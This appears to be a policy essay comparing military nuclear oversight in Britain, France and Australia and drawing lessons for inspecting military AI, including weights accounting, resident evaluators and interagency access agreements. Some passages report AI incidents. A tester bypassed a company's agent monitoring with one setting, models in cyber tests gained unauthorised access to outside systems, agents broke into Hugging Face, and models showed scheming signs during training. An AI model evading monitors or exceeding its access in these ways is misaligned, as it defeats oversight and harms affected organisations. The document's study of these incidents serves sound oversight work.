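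According to UK Defence Journal's *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*, ONR used its powers at AWE to issue a safety notice over a breach in the handling of explosives, and AWE has since fixed the problem. A civilian regulator can evidently enforce the law inside a weapons establishment without controlling what the weapons are for.

The arrangement is weaker where ONR has to rely on DNSR's assurances. ONR's inspectors cannot repeat DNSR's analysis of the weapon, so their judgement of the building can be no more reliable than the assurance they receive. ONR warns inspectors in its guidance that regulating defence sites is "not straightforward", and attributes this partly to the priority the government gives to keeping a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times.

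A shared boundary can also leave work that neither regulator checks closely. In March 2026, ONR (2026) answered a freedom of information request from someone who had raised concerns about named personnel at Devonport. It held no guidance on how its boundary with DNSR applies to the licence condition on staff competence, because it treats the conditions as a group. ONR has legal power to inspect contractors that supply plant or equipment affecting nuclear safety, but it had not audited any such contractor's competence records at Devonport in two years. It had reviewed the training or competence of the dockyard company's own staff in four inspections, all concerning dockside cranes. This does not establish that anyone there was unqualified. DNSR may have made its own checks, but it publishes so little that an outsider cannot tell.

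### The plan to merge them

The taskforce, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, wanted to end the overlap. Its November 2025 report found that DNSR relied heavily on contractors, which undermined its oversight and led it to repeat technical work that site operators had already done. Operators with two regulators often had to satisfy both about the same equipment. The report recommended merging DNSR and ONR, with a "defence enclave" for military work. DNSR's staff could then draw on ONR's experts in reactor physics, earthquakes and digital control systems.

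The taskforce's conditions would keep much of the old division inside the new organisation. The defence branch would still regulate in-service submarine reactors "without interference from civil statutory regulation". It would still write separate policy where the Defence Secretary required it, apply military exemptions, and keep information critical to allies' defence away from civilian oversight. The ministry's freedom of information process would continue to govern its documents. Military inspectors would work for a civilian organisation but would gain no new legal power over submarines under these conditions.

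The same report proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to settle disputes between regulators. A few members with security clearances would handle defence cases without public hearings or published decisions, and the Defence Secretary might have the final say. The Commission would have no authority over decisions on operating or deploying naval reactors and nuclear weapons.

In *Building our nuclear nation*, published in March 2026, UK ministers accepted the merger and promised a "firewall" for critical national security. They planned to make the first changes in autumn 2026 and finish by the end of 2028, subject to safeguards for national security and international commitments. In the foreword, the Prime Minister promised to implement the whole programme by the end of 2027, a year before the merger was due to be complete.

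As an interim step, ONR became the default lead regulator for large projects involving several regulators, including DNSR, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). A bill that the government announced in May would formalise the merger, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, said in June that he recognised its potential benefits, S&P Global reported. He is not neutral, because his organisation would grow.

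The wider reforms have been slow. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, Wangmo (2026) reported at the end of September in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting told the House of Commons that his ministry had begun carrying out the recommendations before the necessary changes in law, according to UA.News' *Ministry of Defence begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*, which relays a British report.

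The merger would make DNSR's inspectors more independent of the ministry, but another planned change could make ONR less independent. The UK government intends to let ONR take account of national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions. An inspector who finds a fault at a warhead plant could then lawfully consider how a shutdown would affect the nuclear deterrent. Someone arguably should weigh that effect, since keeping the deterrent running matters too. But if the safety regulator does it, Parliament and the public may not find out how dangerous the inspector thought the fault was.

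### France: the decision on secrecy also chooses the regulator

France separates its military and civilian regulators more completely. Its Defence Code puts secret nuclear installations, naval reactors and other military nuclear systems under a "delegate" for nuclear safety, who leads the defence nuclear safety authority. The delegate's staff review safety cases and inspect sites. The delegate answers to the defence and energy ministers, who make the main authorisation decisions.

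In France, the Prime Minister decides which installations count as secret, and therefore who regulates them. In 2016, for example, the government removed part of the Tricastin site in southern France, where operators store uranium, from the secret category, and the civilian regulator took over that part. The regulators' jurisdictions in France therefore have clear boundaries on a map, whereas in Britain they change as the explosives move. The French government can also take an installation away from the civilian regulator by classifying it as secret.

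The civilian regulator is much more independent of ministers. It is run by five commissioners who serve fixed six-year terms. The President of the Republic appoints three, and the heads of the two houses of Parliament appoint one each. Since January 2025 it has been called the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection, after Parliament merged the old regulator with the state's institute of radiation experts.

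The merger caused its own dispute about independence. The institute's experts used to assess a reactor's safety while a different body decided what to do about it. Opponents, including staff unions, feared that experts would be less frank once they worked for the decision-maker. Supporters argued that one organisation could work faster as France built new reactors. The National Assembly rejected the merger in 2023 but approved it in 2024.

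The reform also removed an outside check on military nuclear work, although the debate in France was mostly about the civilian side. The institute had advised the defence authority too, and its defence specialists moved to the Ministry of the Armed Forces. The delegate can still get expert advice from people with clearances, but they now work for a ministry that operates nuclear weapons.

Local information commissions near the secret sites give residents and elected councillors some chance to ask questions. The commissions receive unclassified material, mostly about emissions and emergency plans, and have no power over the installations.

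### Australia: strong powers under the defence minister

Australia had no nuclear-powered ships when it agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States, so it could design a regulator before any arrived. The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Act 2024 created the regulator, which began work in late 2025. The law requires a licence for specified work on naval reactors and their materials. It covers the submarines and designated zones, which were at first the Stirling naval base in Western Australia and the Osborne shipyard in South Australia.

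On paper, this regulator is much stronger than DNSR. Its powers come from an act of Parliament, and carrying out regulated work without a licence is an offence, even though most licence holders belong to the government. Its inspectors have a legal right of access, and it can suspend or cancel a licence.

The dispute was over the role of the defence minister, who appoints the regulator's director-general and is also responsible for the Navy and the Australian Submarine Agency, which is acquiring the submarines. Environmental groups, anti-nuclear campaigners and the Greens argued that this arrangement conflicts with the international principle that a nuclear regulator should be effectively independent of those who use or promote the technology. They wanted the regulator to answer to a minister who is not responsible for delivering the submarines.

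When Parliament was considering the new law, a civilian body was already regulating part of Australia's submarine programme. The radiation regulator, ARPANSA, answers to the health minister and has long licensed the Defence Department's use of radioactive material. In July 2024 it gave the Submarine Agency a licence to prepare a site at the Stirling naval base for a building that would handle low-level radioactive waste from submarines.

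The government replied that the new regulator would be legally independent of the Defence Force, the Defence Department and the Submarine Agency. Ministers also wanted a specialist body that could handle submarine reactor secrets, many of which belong to Australia's partners. Parliament left the regulator under the defence minister, who can also direct it on national security grounds, so the law protects its inspectors more securely from military orders than from the minister's.

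British experience suggests that moving the regulator to another minister also has drawbacks. ONR answers to the Work and Pensions Secretary because it began as part of the workplace safety regulator. Many people told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce that this weakened accountability, because the department has no other interest in nuclear regulation. Others worried that ONR would lose independence under a department that promotes nuclear technology. The taskforce found no clear answer and left ONR where it was. An oversight body that has to examine a powerful ministry is probably safer under a minister with no stake in the work it oversees, although such a minister may do little to defend the body when it needs help.

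### Civilians inside the fence, or a regulator outside the chain of command

Anyone designing a similar arrangement has to choose between a civilian regulator and a military one, or combine them. A civilian regulator can work on military sites, overseeing hazards that it can judge without the most sensitive secrets. A military regulator can see everything, including the weapon's design, but needs protection from the people who want the work finished.

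There is little evidence on which arrangement is safer. Serious nuclear accidents are rare, the three countries run very different programmes, and the military regulators publish too little for a fair comparison of their records. Australia's regulator is too new to have much of a record. The criticism of DNSR by Fingleton's taskforce is the most useful official assessment, but the taskforce was told to speed up construction, and it was at least as concerned about duplication and cost as about missed dangers. Its finding that DNSR lacked expertise is more telling, because a regulator that hires contractors to understand a safety case may not notice what they leave out.

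The British record shows that civilians can inspect a nuclear weapons factory without making its work impossible. ONR and its predecessor have inspected AWE under a licence since the late 1990s, and Britain has kept its deterrent at sea throughout. The record is weaker evidence that civilian inspectors make the work safer, because AWE also has DNSR and its own safety staff.

Combining a civilian body with a military regulator seems the better design where the secret part of a system can be separated from the rest. If it can't, the civilian body will depend on the military regulator's assurances on the most important questions. The military regulator should therefore have statutory powers, as Australia's does, and enough specialists of its own to do the work. In either case, the right to investigate any accident, which ONR kept in 2015, would be worth copying. It lets a civilian body check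 the military regulator's assurances against what happened, but only after an accident.

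## What carries over from nuclear sites to software and model weights

Nuclear inspectors have physical advantages that software inspectors lack. A reactor stays in one place, instruments can measure its radiation, and inspectors can count its fuel. A model's weights are a file, which anyone with the right access can copy, move or alter without any visible physical change. Inspection methods that depend on the physics of nuclear material mostly fail for AI, but inspectors can still use most of the methods that depend on seeing people, records and working systems.

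| Feature of nuclear oversight | Nearest AI counterpart | Does the inspection method survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed site | Data centre, plus any other device running a copy | In part: a visit shows how people run the system, but not where else it runs |
| Measurable hazard | Error rate on a stated task in stated conditions | Measurement does, but there is no agreed limit |
| Material that inspectors can count | Weights file | No; access logs, hardware and version records have to replace the count |
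| Slow change | Deployment configuration: weights, instructions, tools and data connections | Only with rules on which changes need a new test |
| Resident inspectors | Evaluators working inside the programme office | Yes, if they can use the live system |
| Documented safety case | The same document, with evidence from the training run | Yes, if somebody keeps it up to date |
| Accidents that show | Errors in the logs, compared with what really happened | Weakly, because many errors leave no trace |

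### Why counting fails

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Much of this work is bookkeeping. A plant's operator divides it into accounting areas and records whatever enters or leaves each one. IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* explains how these records give a "book inventory", the amount that ought to be there. The operator then measures what is there, and the difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

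MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. If a store starts with 100 fuel assemblies, receives 20 and ships 30, it should hold 90. If inspectors find 89, the MUF is one, which means somebody has made a mistake or taken an assembly.

Even nuclear material accounting is less exact when the material is a powder or a liquid. At a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent. If 800 kilograms of plutonium pass through in an accounting period, the uncertainty is 8 kilograms, the amount the agency considers potentially enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

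Material accounting works for plutonium because the same kilogram cannot be in two places, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original where it was. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits, or 10 billion bits, per second can copy it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. If the thief keeps the transfer out of the records, the accounts for the original server still balance after the theft: (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0.

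Nuclear inspectors also have more time to detect a theft than inspectors of model weights would. When the IAEA plans its inspections, it considers how long it would take to turn stolen material into bomb parts. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Copied weights need no conversion, and a thief with suitable computers could run them the same day. A monthly inspection would catch missing spent fuel in time but would come far too late for stolen weights.

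Security staff can slow the copying by limiting the outgoing link. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes about 93 days to leave. They would also have to control every other way out, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

An oversight body needs to know whether the model has been stolen, and also whether the model it tested is the one analysts are using. Access logs can show who opened, copied or replaced the weights file. The logs are better evidence if a copy of them goes straight to storage that the programme office cannot edit.

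Version records can include a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file. Changing a single parameter changes the code, so matching hashes show that the tested and deployed files are identical. A match does not rule out other copies, however, and a search for the original hash would miss any that had been altered. For example, someone could compress the weights to half a byte each, producing a 500-gigabyte file with a different hash and often very similar behaviour.

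Hardware is the only part of the system that inspectors can still count. A one-terabyte model needs several high-end chips working together, and inspectors can compare the servers they find with purchase records. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that checks on chips could make AI treaties about as verifiable as nuclear arms control if governments prepare the technology and the inspection rights early. His argument applies to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and it offers little help with a small image-recognition model that runs on a laptop or a drone. Counting also shows only that a computer exists. An inspector would need something like attestation, a signed report from the hardware, to establish which model the computer is running.

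### What an inspector learns by being there

A data centre is the obvious counterpart of a nuclear site, but its racks of computers look much the same whatever they are running. The same model may also be running in another data centre or at a forward base. An oversight body therefore has to ask the programme office for a list of deployments, and it cannot tell whether the list is complete by inspecting one building.

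On-site work can still find faults that remote testing would miss. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single software setting relabelled the agents' activity, so it bypassed the monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model alone in a civilian laboratory could not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

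Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at commercial nuclear plants, each of which has at least two. They argue that companies change their internal systems too often for occasional visits to give lasting assurance. Before their paper appeared, Anthropic's chief executive had committed to hosting a team with ongoing access.

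For military AI, a resident inspector's desk would belong in the programme office, where staff decide on changes and read users' complaints, more than in the data centre. The Pentagon cannot have two residents for every use of AI. It reported 378 uses to GAO, which would require 756 residents, nearly seven times the staff of the nuclear weapons safety board. It would be more realistic to put residents on shared platforms such as Maven and visit the rest. Residents can grow too close to their hosts, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues based elsewhere periodically review the residents' findings.

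### A hazard without an agreed limit

Radiation has units, instruments and legal limits, such as the 25 millirem a year that the NRC uses when it monitors cleaned-up military land. But *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes how AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on regulators to reconsider the principles behind these limits. These principles include the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any additional radiation adds some risk, and the rule that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf object that no replacement has been properly tested.

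Executive orders also asked the NRC to consult the Pentagon and the Energy Department about radiation exposure limits. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that both departments have an incentive to speed up AI adoption and lack relevant experience. The second criticism seems unfair to the Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, but both departments do have a conflict of interest. Even so, both sides of this argument can state their preferred limit in the same unit.

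Military AI has no agreed limit on error rates. In the invented case of the launcher-spotting model, fewer than one in five of the vehicles it flagged in the desert were launchers, and only one in 21 in the snow. Either figure might be acceptable if a flag only sends a second drone to look, but not if it leads straight to a missile strike. The tolerable rate therefore depends on what people do with the output and how urgently they need it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives testers no number to work with.

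An oversight body probably should not decide how many mistaken strikes are acceptable, because that judgement belongs to the people who answer for the conduct of the war. But it can ask the programme office to write down its limit before the test. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a proposal to borrow the nuclear principle of "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that they keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Without licensing power, the oversight body could not stop an office from fielding a model that exceeded its limit, but the office would at least have to raise the limit openly.

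### When a changed model is a new system

Reactors change slowly, partly because of the rules. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, an operator can make many changes without the agency's approval. It needs approval if a change would, for example, increase the frequency of an accident more than minimally or make a new kind of accident possible. The review can take months.

A programme office can substantially alter an AI system in a day by loading new weights, rewriting the model's standing instructions, giving it a new tool, or connecting it to new data. Charnock and colleagues list changes that could invalidate an earlier assessment, including a large gain in capability, more computing power for each answer, wider access to tools, and altered monitoring or permissions.

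The NRC's rule is a sensible way to sort such changes because it is based on their effect on the earlier safety analysis rather than their size. Similarly, an altered AI system should count as new if the old test results no longer predict how it will perform, or if it can do something that nobody tested. For the launcher-spotting model, the rules might look like this.

| Change | New system? | What the oversight body should ask for |
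|---|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Yes | A full test |
| Compressed copy of the same weights | Yes, until a comparison shows otherwise | Both versions run on the same images |
| New instructions or a new alert threshold | Yes, if they change the task or the balance between missed launchers and false alarms | A repeat of the affected tests |
| New tool or permission, such as redirecting a drone | Yes | Tests of how the model uses it and whether an operator can stop it |
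| New type of sensor, such as infrared | Yes | Tests on images from that sensor |
| More footage from the same sensor and region | No | A log entry and occasional sampling |
| New region, or flags sent directly to a commander | Yes, even if the software is identical | Tests in the new conditions |
| Security update to the server | Usually no | A short fixed test to confirm that the results are the same |

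A system's move to a new region is easy to overlook because no engineer has changed the system, but in the invented case, moving from desert to snow invalidated the original test results. Ten minor edits to the instructions might also each pass a quick check and together produce a noticeably different system, so the oversight body should require a full test after a fixed period, however small the changes have been.

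A department that wants the latest commercial models within 30 days of release would find these rules demanding. Every release brings new weights, and an evaluator who needed two months for a full test would never catch up with a supplier that released a model every month. The oversight body could save time by keeping a standard set of automated tests that can be rerun overnight, leaving its experts to examine whatever is new.

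Inspectors would also have to find out when something had changed. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that many events that should prompt a review are visible only to the organisation under review, which may report them late or dispute their importance. If the hash of the software or model weights changed without notice from the programme office, inspectors would have a reason to ask why.

### A safety case that starts with the training run

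The system keeps changing, so its safety case has to change too. British regulators already require a safety case at the warhead factory. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers start the safety case during development and maintain it until the system is taken apart.

According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI usually begin after the model has been trained. The developer tests the model for dangerous behaviour and, if none is found, argues that it is safe to release. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where confidence in an aircraft comes from engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made.

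The training run is the nearest AI equivalent of building a plant, and evaluators may not be able to tell from the finished model what happened during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research by the AI evaluation group Apollo Research suggesting that signs of scheming can appear partway through training and be invisible in the released version. They also cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which explicit remarks about being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent during one stage of training. An evaluator with access to saved intermediate versions could look for such changes, much as the nuclear safety board's engineers found unsuitable pipe fittings in the plans of an unfinished plant.

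The earlier versions of a commercial model belong to its developer, and the programme office may never have seen them. If a civilian body had a right of access only to the Pentagon, the safety case it received would leave out the model's early development. The body would also need the developer's records, perhaps through CAISI's agreements.

Software might help keep the document current. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a system that automatically reopens the affected parts of a safety case when one of its assumptions fails. If the case for the launcher-spotting model assumed desert footage, the system would reopen the claim about the model's accuracy when the first images of snow arrived. It would detect the failure of an assumption only if somebody had written that assumption down.

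### Failures that nobody notices

Radiation can reveal an accident that a government would rather hide. In 1986, fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms at a Swedish power station before the Soviet Union had announced the disaster. An AI model's mistakes in identifying targets leave no such trail. If a commander strikes a lorry that the model misidentified as a launcher, the explosion may destroy the evidence, and the military may record that it destroyed a launcher. If the model overlooks a real launcher, there may never be a record of it.

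AI companies have missed their own serious failures. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents initially went undetected, as Charnock and colleagues note.

A right to investigate accidents, like the one Britain's civilian regulator kept at the warhead factory, is therefore of little use unless somebody looks for accidents. Hatz describes a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. For the launcher-spotting model, these could include any strike on a flagged vehicle that later evidence suggests was not a launcher. The logs would need to keep the image, the model's flag, the analyst's decision and how long the analyst took. Reviewers should also check a random sample of vehicles that the model did not flag, since otherwise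 they would be unlikely to find the launchers it missed.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that AI differs too much from nuclear technology to be governed on the same model. Nuclear controls work because bombs and reactors need plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of suppliers can withhold. AI has no equivalent ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced ones into China, and better algorithms can reduce the need for them. AI is also useful in nearly every field, and its military value grows gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

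A critic could argue that nuclear-style inspection of military AI would be worse than none, because commanders would trust the inspected system more than they should. Inspectors might certify a version that the programme office replaced the following week, or report that all copies were accounted for when they had no means of knowing. A single inspectorate might also lack the necessary expertise, because a targeting model and a logistics model fail in different ways, whereas radiation obeys the same physics in every plant.

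This is a convincing argument against copying the physical methods. It is weaker against civilian inspection in general, because Horowitz and Kahn are mainly concerned with attempts to stop AI from spreading between countries. They would rather build on existing bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, and existing practices, such as weapons testing. But their alternative still requires access and enough staff to use it. The Food and Drug Administration sends inspectors into factories, sometimes unannounced, and the Pentagon's weapons testing office lost about half its staff in 2025.

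The comparison with physical nuclear sites also fits some AI systems better than others. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that can be monitored. By that standard, a very large model in an accredited data centre is a reasonable candidate for hardware checks, but a small one aboard a drone is not.

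Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. She finds that researchers often use nuclear history in ways that do not require the technologies to be alike, such as identifying policies that would fail for AI. The works she reviews on domestic safety regulation tend to recommend an external body that has a clear mandate and deep technical expertise and oversees a system throughout its life. Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, so most of them would be expected to find some, as they did. Many also draw on the NRC or the Federal Aviation Administration, which have licensing power.

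A recent AI investigation provides better evidence that the institutional lessons transfer. In July and August 2026, METR and another group, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They were short of access and staff, as nuclear inspectors have often been.

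Inspectors need independence whether the hazard is plutonium or software, because an inspector whose budget, appointment or next job depends on the programme office has a reason to be lenient. Most of what the US Energy Department refused the nuclear safety board in 2026 was access to meetings, schedules and routine reports. An AI programme office has these too and could withhold them as easily.

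## Writing the agreement between the two agencies

An oversight body can protect its access to meetings, schedules and routine reports by listing them in a memorandum of understanding. The most detailed American model is the 2022 agreement between DNFSB and the Energy Department. It consists of a three-page memorandum, signed in February, and a longer document that career staff agreed a few months later, the Department of Energy's *Supplementary Agreement for Memorandum of Understanding* (2022). By 2026 the department was refusing some of the access it had promised, so other agencies can learn as much from the gaps in the text as from its good clauses.

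### Purpose and legal basis

A memorandum cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld. The Pentagon could sign an agreement letting CAISI's engineers test a targeting model, but it could also withdraw its consent. The Board is in a stronger position because a statute gives it a right to information. The 2022 memorandum cites that statute and repeats its two grounds for denying someone information, but the right would survive if either agency ended the memorandum.

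A memorandum also cannot bind a later administration. The 2022 text "does not create any legally enforceable right", and a new Secretary can end it or tell staff to read it narrowly. It doesn't bind companies either, so a programme office that promises access to a contractor's records must also write that access into the contract.

An agreement can settle details too small for a statute, such as who receives which log and by when. It also makes a refusal easier to prove. The opening clause should therefore name the law that grants access and state that nothing in the agreement narrows that access. By contrast, the undated *Agreement for Nuclear Safety Information Exchanges*, between two offices of the NRC and the Energy Department, does not require either agency to provide anything, and their contacts must agree on the content of each exchange. Those terms are adequate for colleagues sharing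 information voluntarily, but an inspector could not use them to obtain anything an agency chose to withhold.

### How NIST gave ground to the NSA

A civilian agency can sign a bad memorandum even if its statute is good. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA control over government computers holding "sensitive but unclassified" information, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, an account by the privacy group EPIC. Congress responded by passing the act of that name, which made NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for those computers' security standards. NIST had to draw on the NSA's guidelines, but only as far as it found them suitable. The President could overrule a standard, but had to do so personally and notify Congress.

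In March 1989, the heads of the two agencies signed a memorandum on carrying out the act. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, said it "provides a structure for discussions" when civilian and national security concerns conflicted. The memorandum set up a working group with three members from each agency, which had to review any planned security technique for consistency with national security before NIST could make it public. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could take the matter to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it might then go to the President. Under the memorandum, "No action shall be taken" in the meantime. This let the NSA, which Congress had made an adviser, delay NIST's work by disagreeing with it.

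Two of Congress's research offices objected. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, gave GAO's view to a House subcommittee that May. He warned that the NSA could delay projects significantly, and that a President could stop a standard before it existed without Congress hearing of it. He also noted that the memorandum listed research duties for the NSA but none for NIST, and required NIST to accept the NSA's ratings of secure systems without further evaluation. Five years later, *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), similarly found that the memorandum appeared to cede much more authority to the NSA than the act had.

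The agencies replied in December 1989 that the NSA had no veto. They wrote that the appeal route covered only a narrow class of techniques whose disclosure could harm national security, and that it applied to research, usually years before a standard. They said they had left out NIST's duties because the act already made them clear. NSA officials later told OTA that the act's procedure would come too late, because NIST would already have published the technique. This is a serious argument, since nobody can recall a published algorithm, but it justifies an early warning to NIST more than an open-ended halt to NIST's work.

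Socolar had asked for any clarifications to go into the memorandum itself. Instead, the agencies attached their letter and didn't change the memorandum's wording, which was still the same in 1994 as far as OTA knew.

The standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic message, is the best test of how this worked. NIST's members of the working group at first preferred RSA, a method that can both sign and encrypt messages. The agencies instead chose an algorithm, developed with NSA funding, that could only sign them. According to OTA, NIST also wanted a royalty-free method, and RSA was patented, so the NSA's preference was not the only reason. The NSA added that the group's minutes gave an incomplete picture and that NIST's managers had agreed with the choice. Officials also pointed out that nobody had used the act's formal appeal to the President, which they took as a sign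 of good relations, though one would also expect no appeals if the NSA could settle its objections before a standard existed.

The relationship came under review again after press reports in 2013 raised suspicions that the NSA had put a trapdoor in a method NIST had endorsed. One expert consulted by NIST's advisers wrote that NIST "must not defer to NSA on security-relevant decisions", according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). The advisers concluded that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", as AFCEA's *Cryptography Advisory Group Addresses NIST Ties to NSA* reported. To do that, NIST needs expert staff as well as a well-drafted clause. By then NIST (2014) had publicly posted its current memorandum with the NSA and begun to re-evaluate it. NIST finished revising its procedures for cryptographic standards in March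 2016.

### Which systems, and who decides

The 2022 memorandum has no special procedure for deciding whether something falls within the Board's remit, so there was no obvious way to resolve the dispute over Pantex's electrical testers. Borderline cases will be more common in AI. The two agencies could list the covered systems by name, which is clear but leaves out any system the programme office starts later. They could instead define a category, such as any model that helps to select targets, which would cover new systems but could lead to arguments about its wording. They could also combine the two by defining the category and having the office send an updated list of everything in it each month. The phrase "systems on which the parties agree" is best avoided, because it would let the office exclude a system by not agreeing.

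The two agencies also have to settle who applies the definition. If the programme office does, the oversight body may never learn what the office left out. That is a reason to let the oversight body judge its own remit, although doing so is uncomfortable, as the Energy Department has argued.

GAO's dealings with the intelligence agencies show the risk of leaving that decision to the agencies under review. In 1988 the Justice Department advised that reporting to the intelligence committees was the only way for Congress to get confidential intelligence information, which shut GAO out. In 2010 Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write the rules for GAO's access, rather than settling the dispute itself. The director had to consult the head of GAO first but could amend the rules later, according to the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United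 States*.

Much of Intelligence Community Directive 114, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), helps auditors. Agencies must presume that they will cooperate, may not refuse GAO categorically, and must look for another way to meet a request they find too sensitive. They must explain any refusal in writing. If GAO makes a recommendation, the agency has 60 days to send Congress a response.

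The exclusions remove much of this access. Agencies may not give GAO information on covert action or on intelligence sources and methods. They also generally withhold material within the intelligence committees' purview if GAO wants it to review "core" capabilities, which include "intelligence analyses and analytical techniques". A language model that summarises intercepted calls is an analytical technique, so GAO probably could not examine how well it works.

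Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned before the directive took effect that agencies might read "core" too broadly, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*. In *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee*, McClanahan (2022), who runs a public interest law firm specialising in national security, argued that the directive left GAO "basically nothing". He cited the CIA's implementing rule, under which the CIA withholds protected material from GAO and sends it to the intelligence committee instead, even when that committee asked GAO to investigate. "Basically nothing" is a slight overstatement, because his testimony also mentions GAO reviews of facilities and contract management, but those subjects are administrative. An AI oversight body that accepted a similar exclusion might be able to audit a model's cost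 but not its error rate.

### Clearances and access lists

The Energy Secretary grants the clearances that the Board's staff need, so the department has some control over who inspects it. In most of the government, the agency that employs someone decides whether they are eligible for a clearance, and other agencies are supposed to accept that decision. An AI oversight body should clear its own staff if the law allows.

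A special access programme approves each person individually, even if they already hold the right clearance. Its managers have good reason to keep the list short, since anyone on it could leak. The agreement could reserve a few places on every covered programme's list for the oversight body to fill with suitably cleared people. One place is too few, because the inspector would have no colleague to check their judgement. The programme office could still reject someone for a specific security reason, given in writing. If the clause instead makes access "subject to programme approval", the office can refuse without giving a reason or leave a request waiting for months.

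ODNI's directive sets conditions that are easier to check. GAO has to name the people who will see the material and confirm that they are cleared and have signed a non-disclosure agreement. If GAO keeps documents, it needs approved storage.

The existence of some programmes is secret, and the body cannot ask to join the access list for a programme it does not know about. At least one of its senior officials therefore needs to see a complete index of the covered programmes.

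### Notice, weights, logs and staff

The Board gives "reasonable advance notice" of visits and, where practicable, an agenda, which it might send four weeks before a large review. Notice lets a site make the right experts available, but it is riskier with software because an office can replace a model in an afternoon. An AI agreement should require the office to preserve the current version and its logs as soon as notice arrives, and should allow a visit at a day's notice after an accident. A clause that requires "mutually convenient" dates would let a busy office postpone a visit until after the model is in use.

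The 2022 memorandum promises resident inspectors access "in a manner equivalent to site employees". Under the Department of Energy's supplement, this could include documents without a request form, databases, electronic logs, automatic notices of abnormal events, and an office with access to classified computers where needed. An inspector who gets the same alerts as the staff doesn't have to guess what to ask for. An AI programme office could also send inspectors its alerts about new model weights, changed instructions and user complaints.

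However, giving the inspector the same access as the office's own employees does not help when those employees lack the records, as they may for a commercial developer's training run. The office's contracts with developers would have to provide access to those records.

The agreement needs a clause specifying how the body gets access to the weights, because a promise of "appropriate access" would let the office send only test scores. If the body receives a copy, it can run any test without revealing the questions, but the copy gives thieves a second target and the developer's licence may forbid it. If the body's engineers run their tests on the office's secure computers, the weights stay where they are, but the office may be able to watch the tests. If the office runs the tests and sends the scores, no secret leaves the building, but the body has to trust the office it is checking. Having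 the body's engineers run tests on the office's computers seems the best default.

The department can propose that its own representative or a union representative attend an interview, but the Board decides who may attend, to the extent that its statute allows. An engineer may be franker about a failed test without a manager present. If the interview clause says only that a liaison office will "arrange" interviews, the liaison officer may sit in on all of them.

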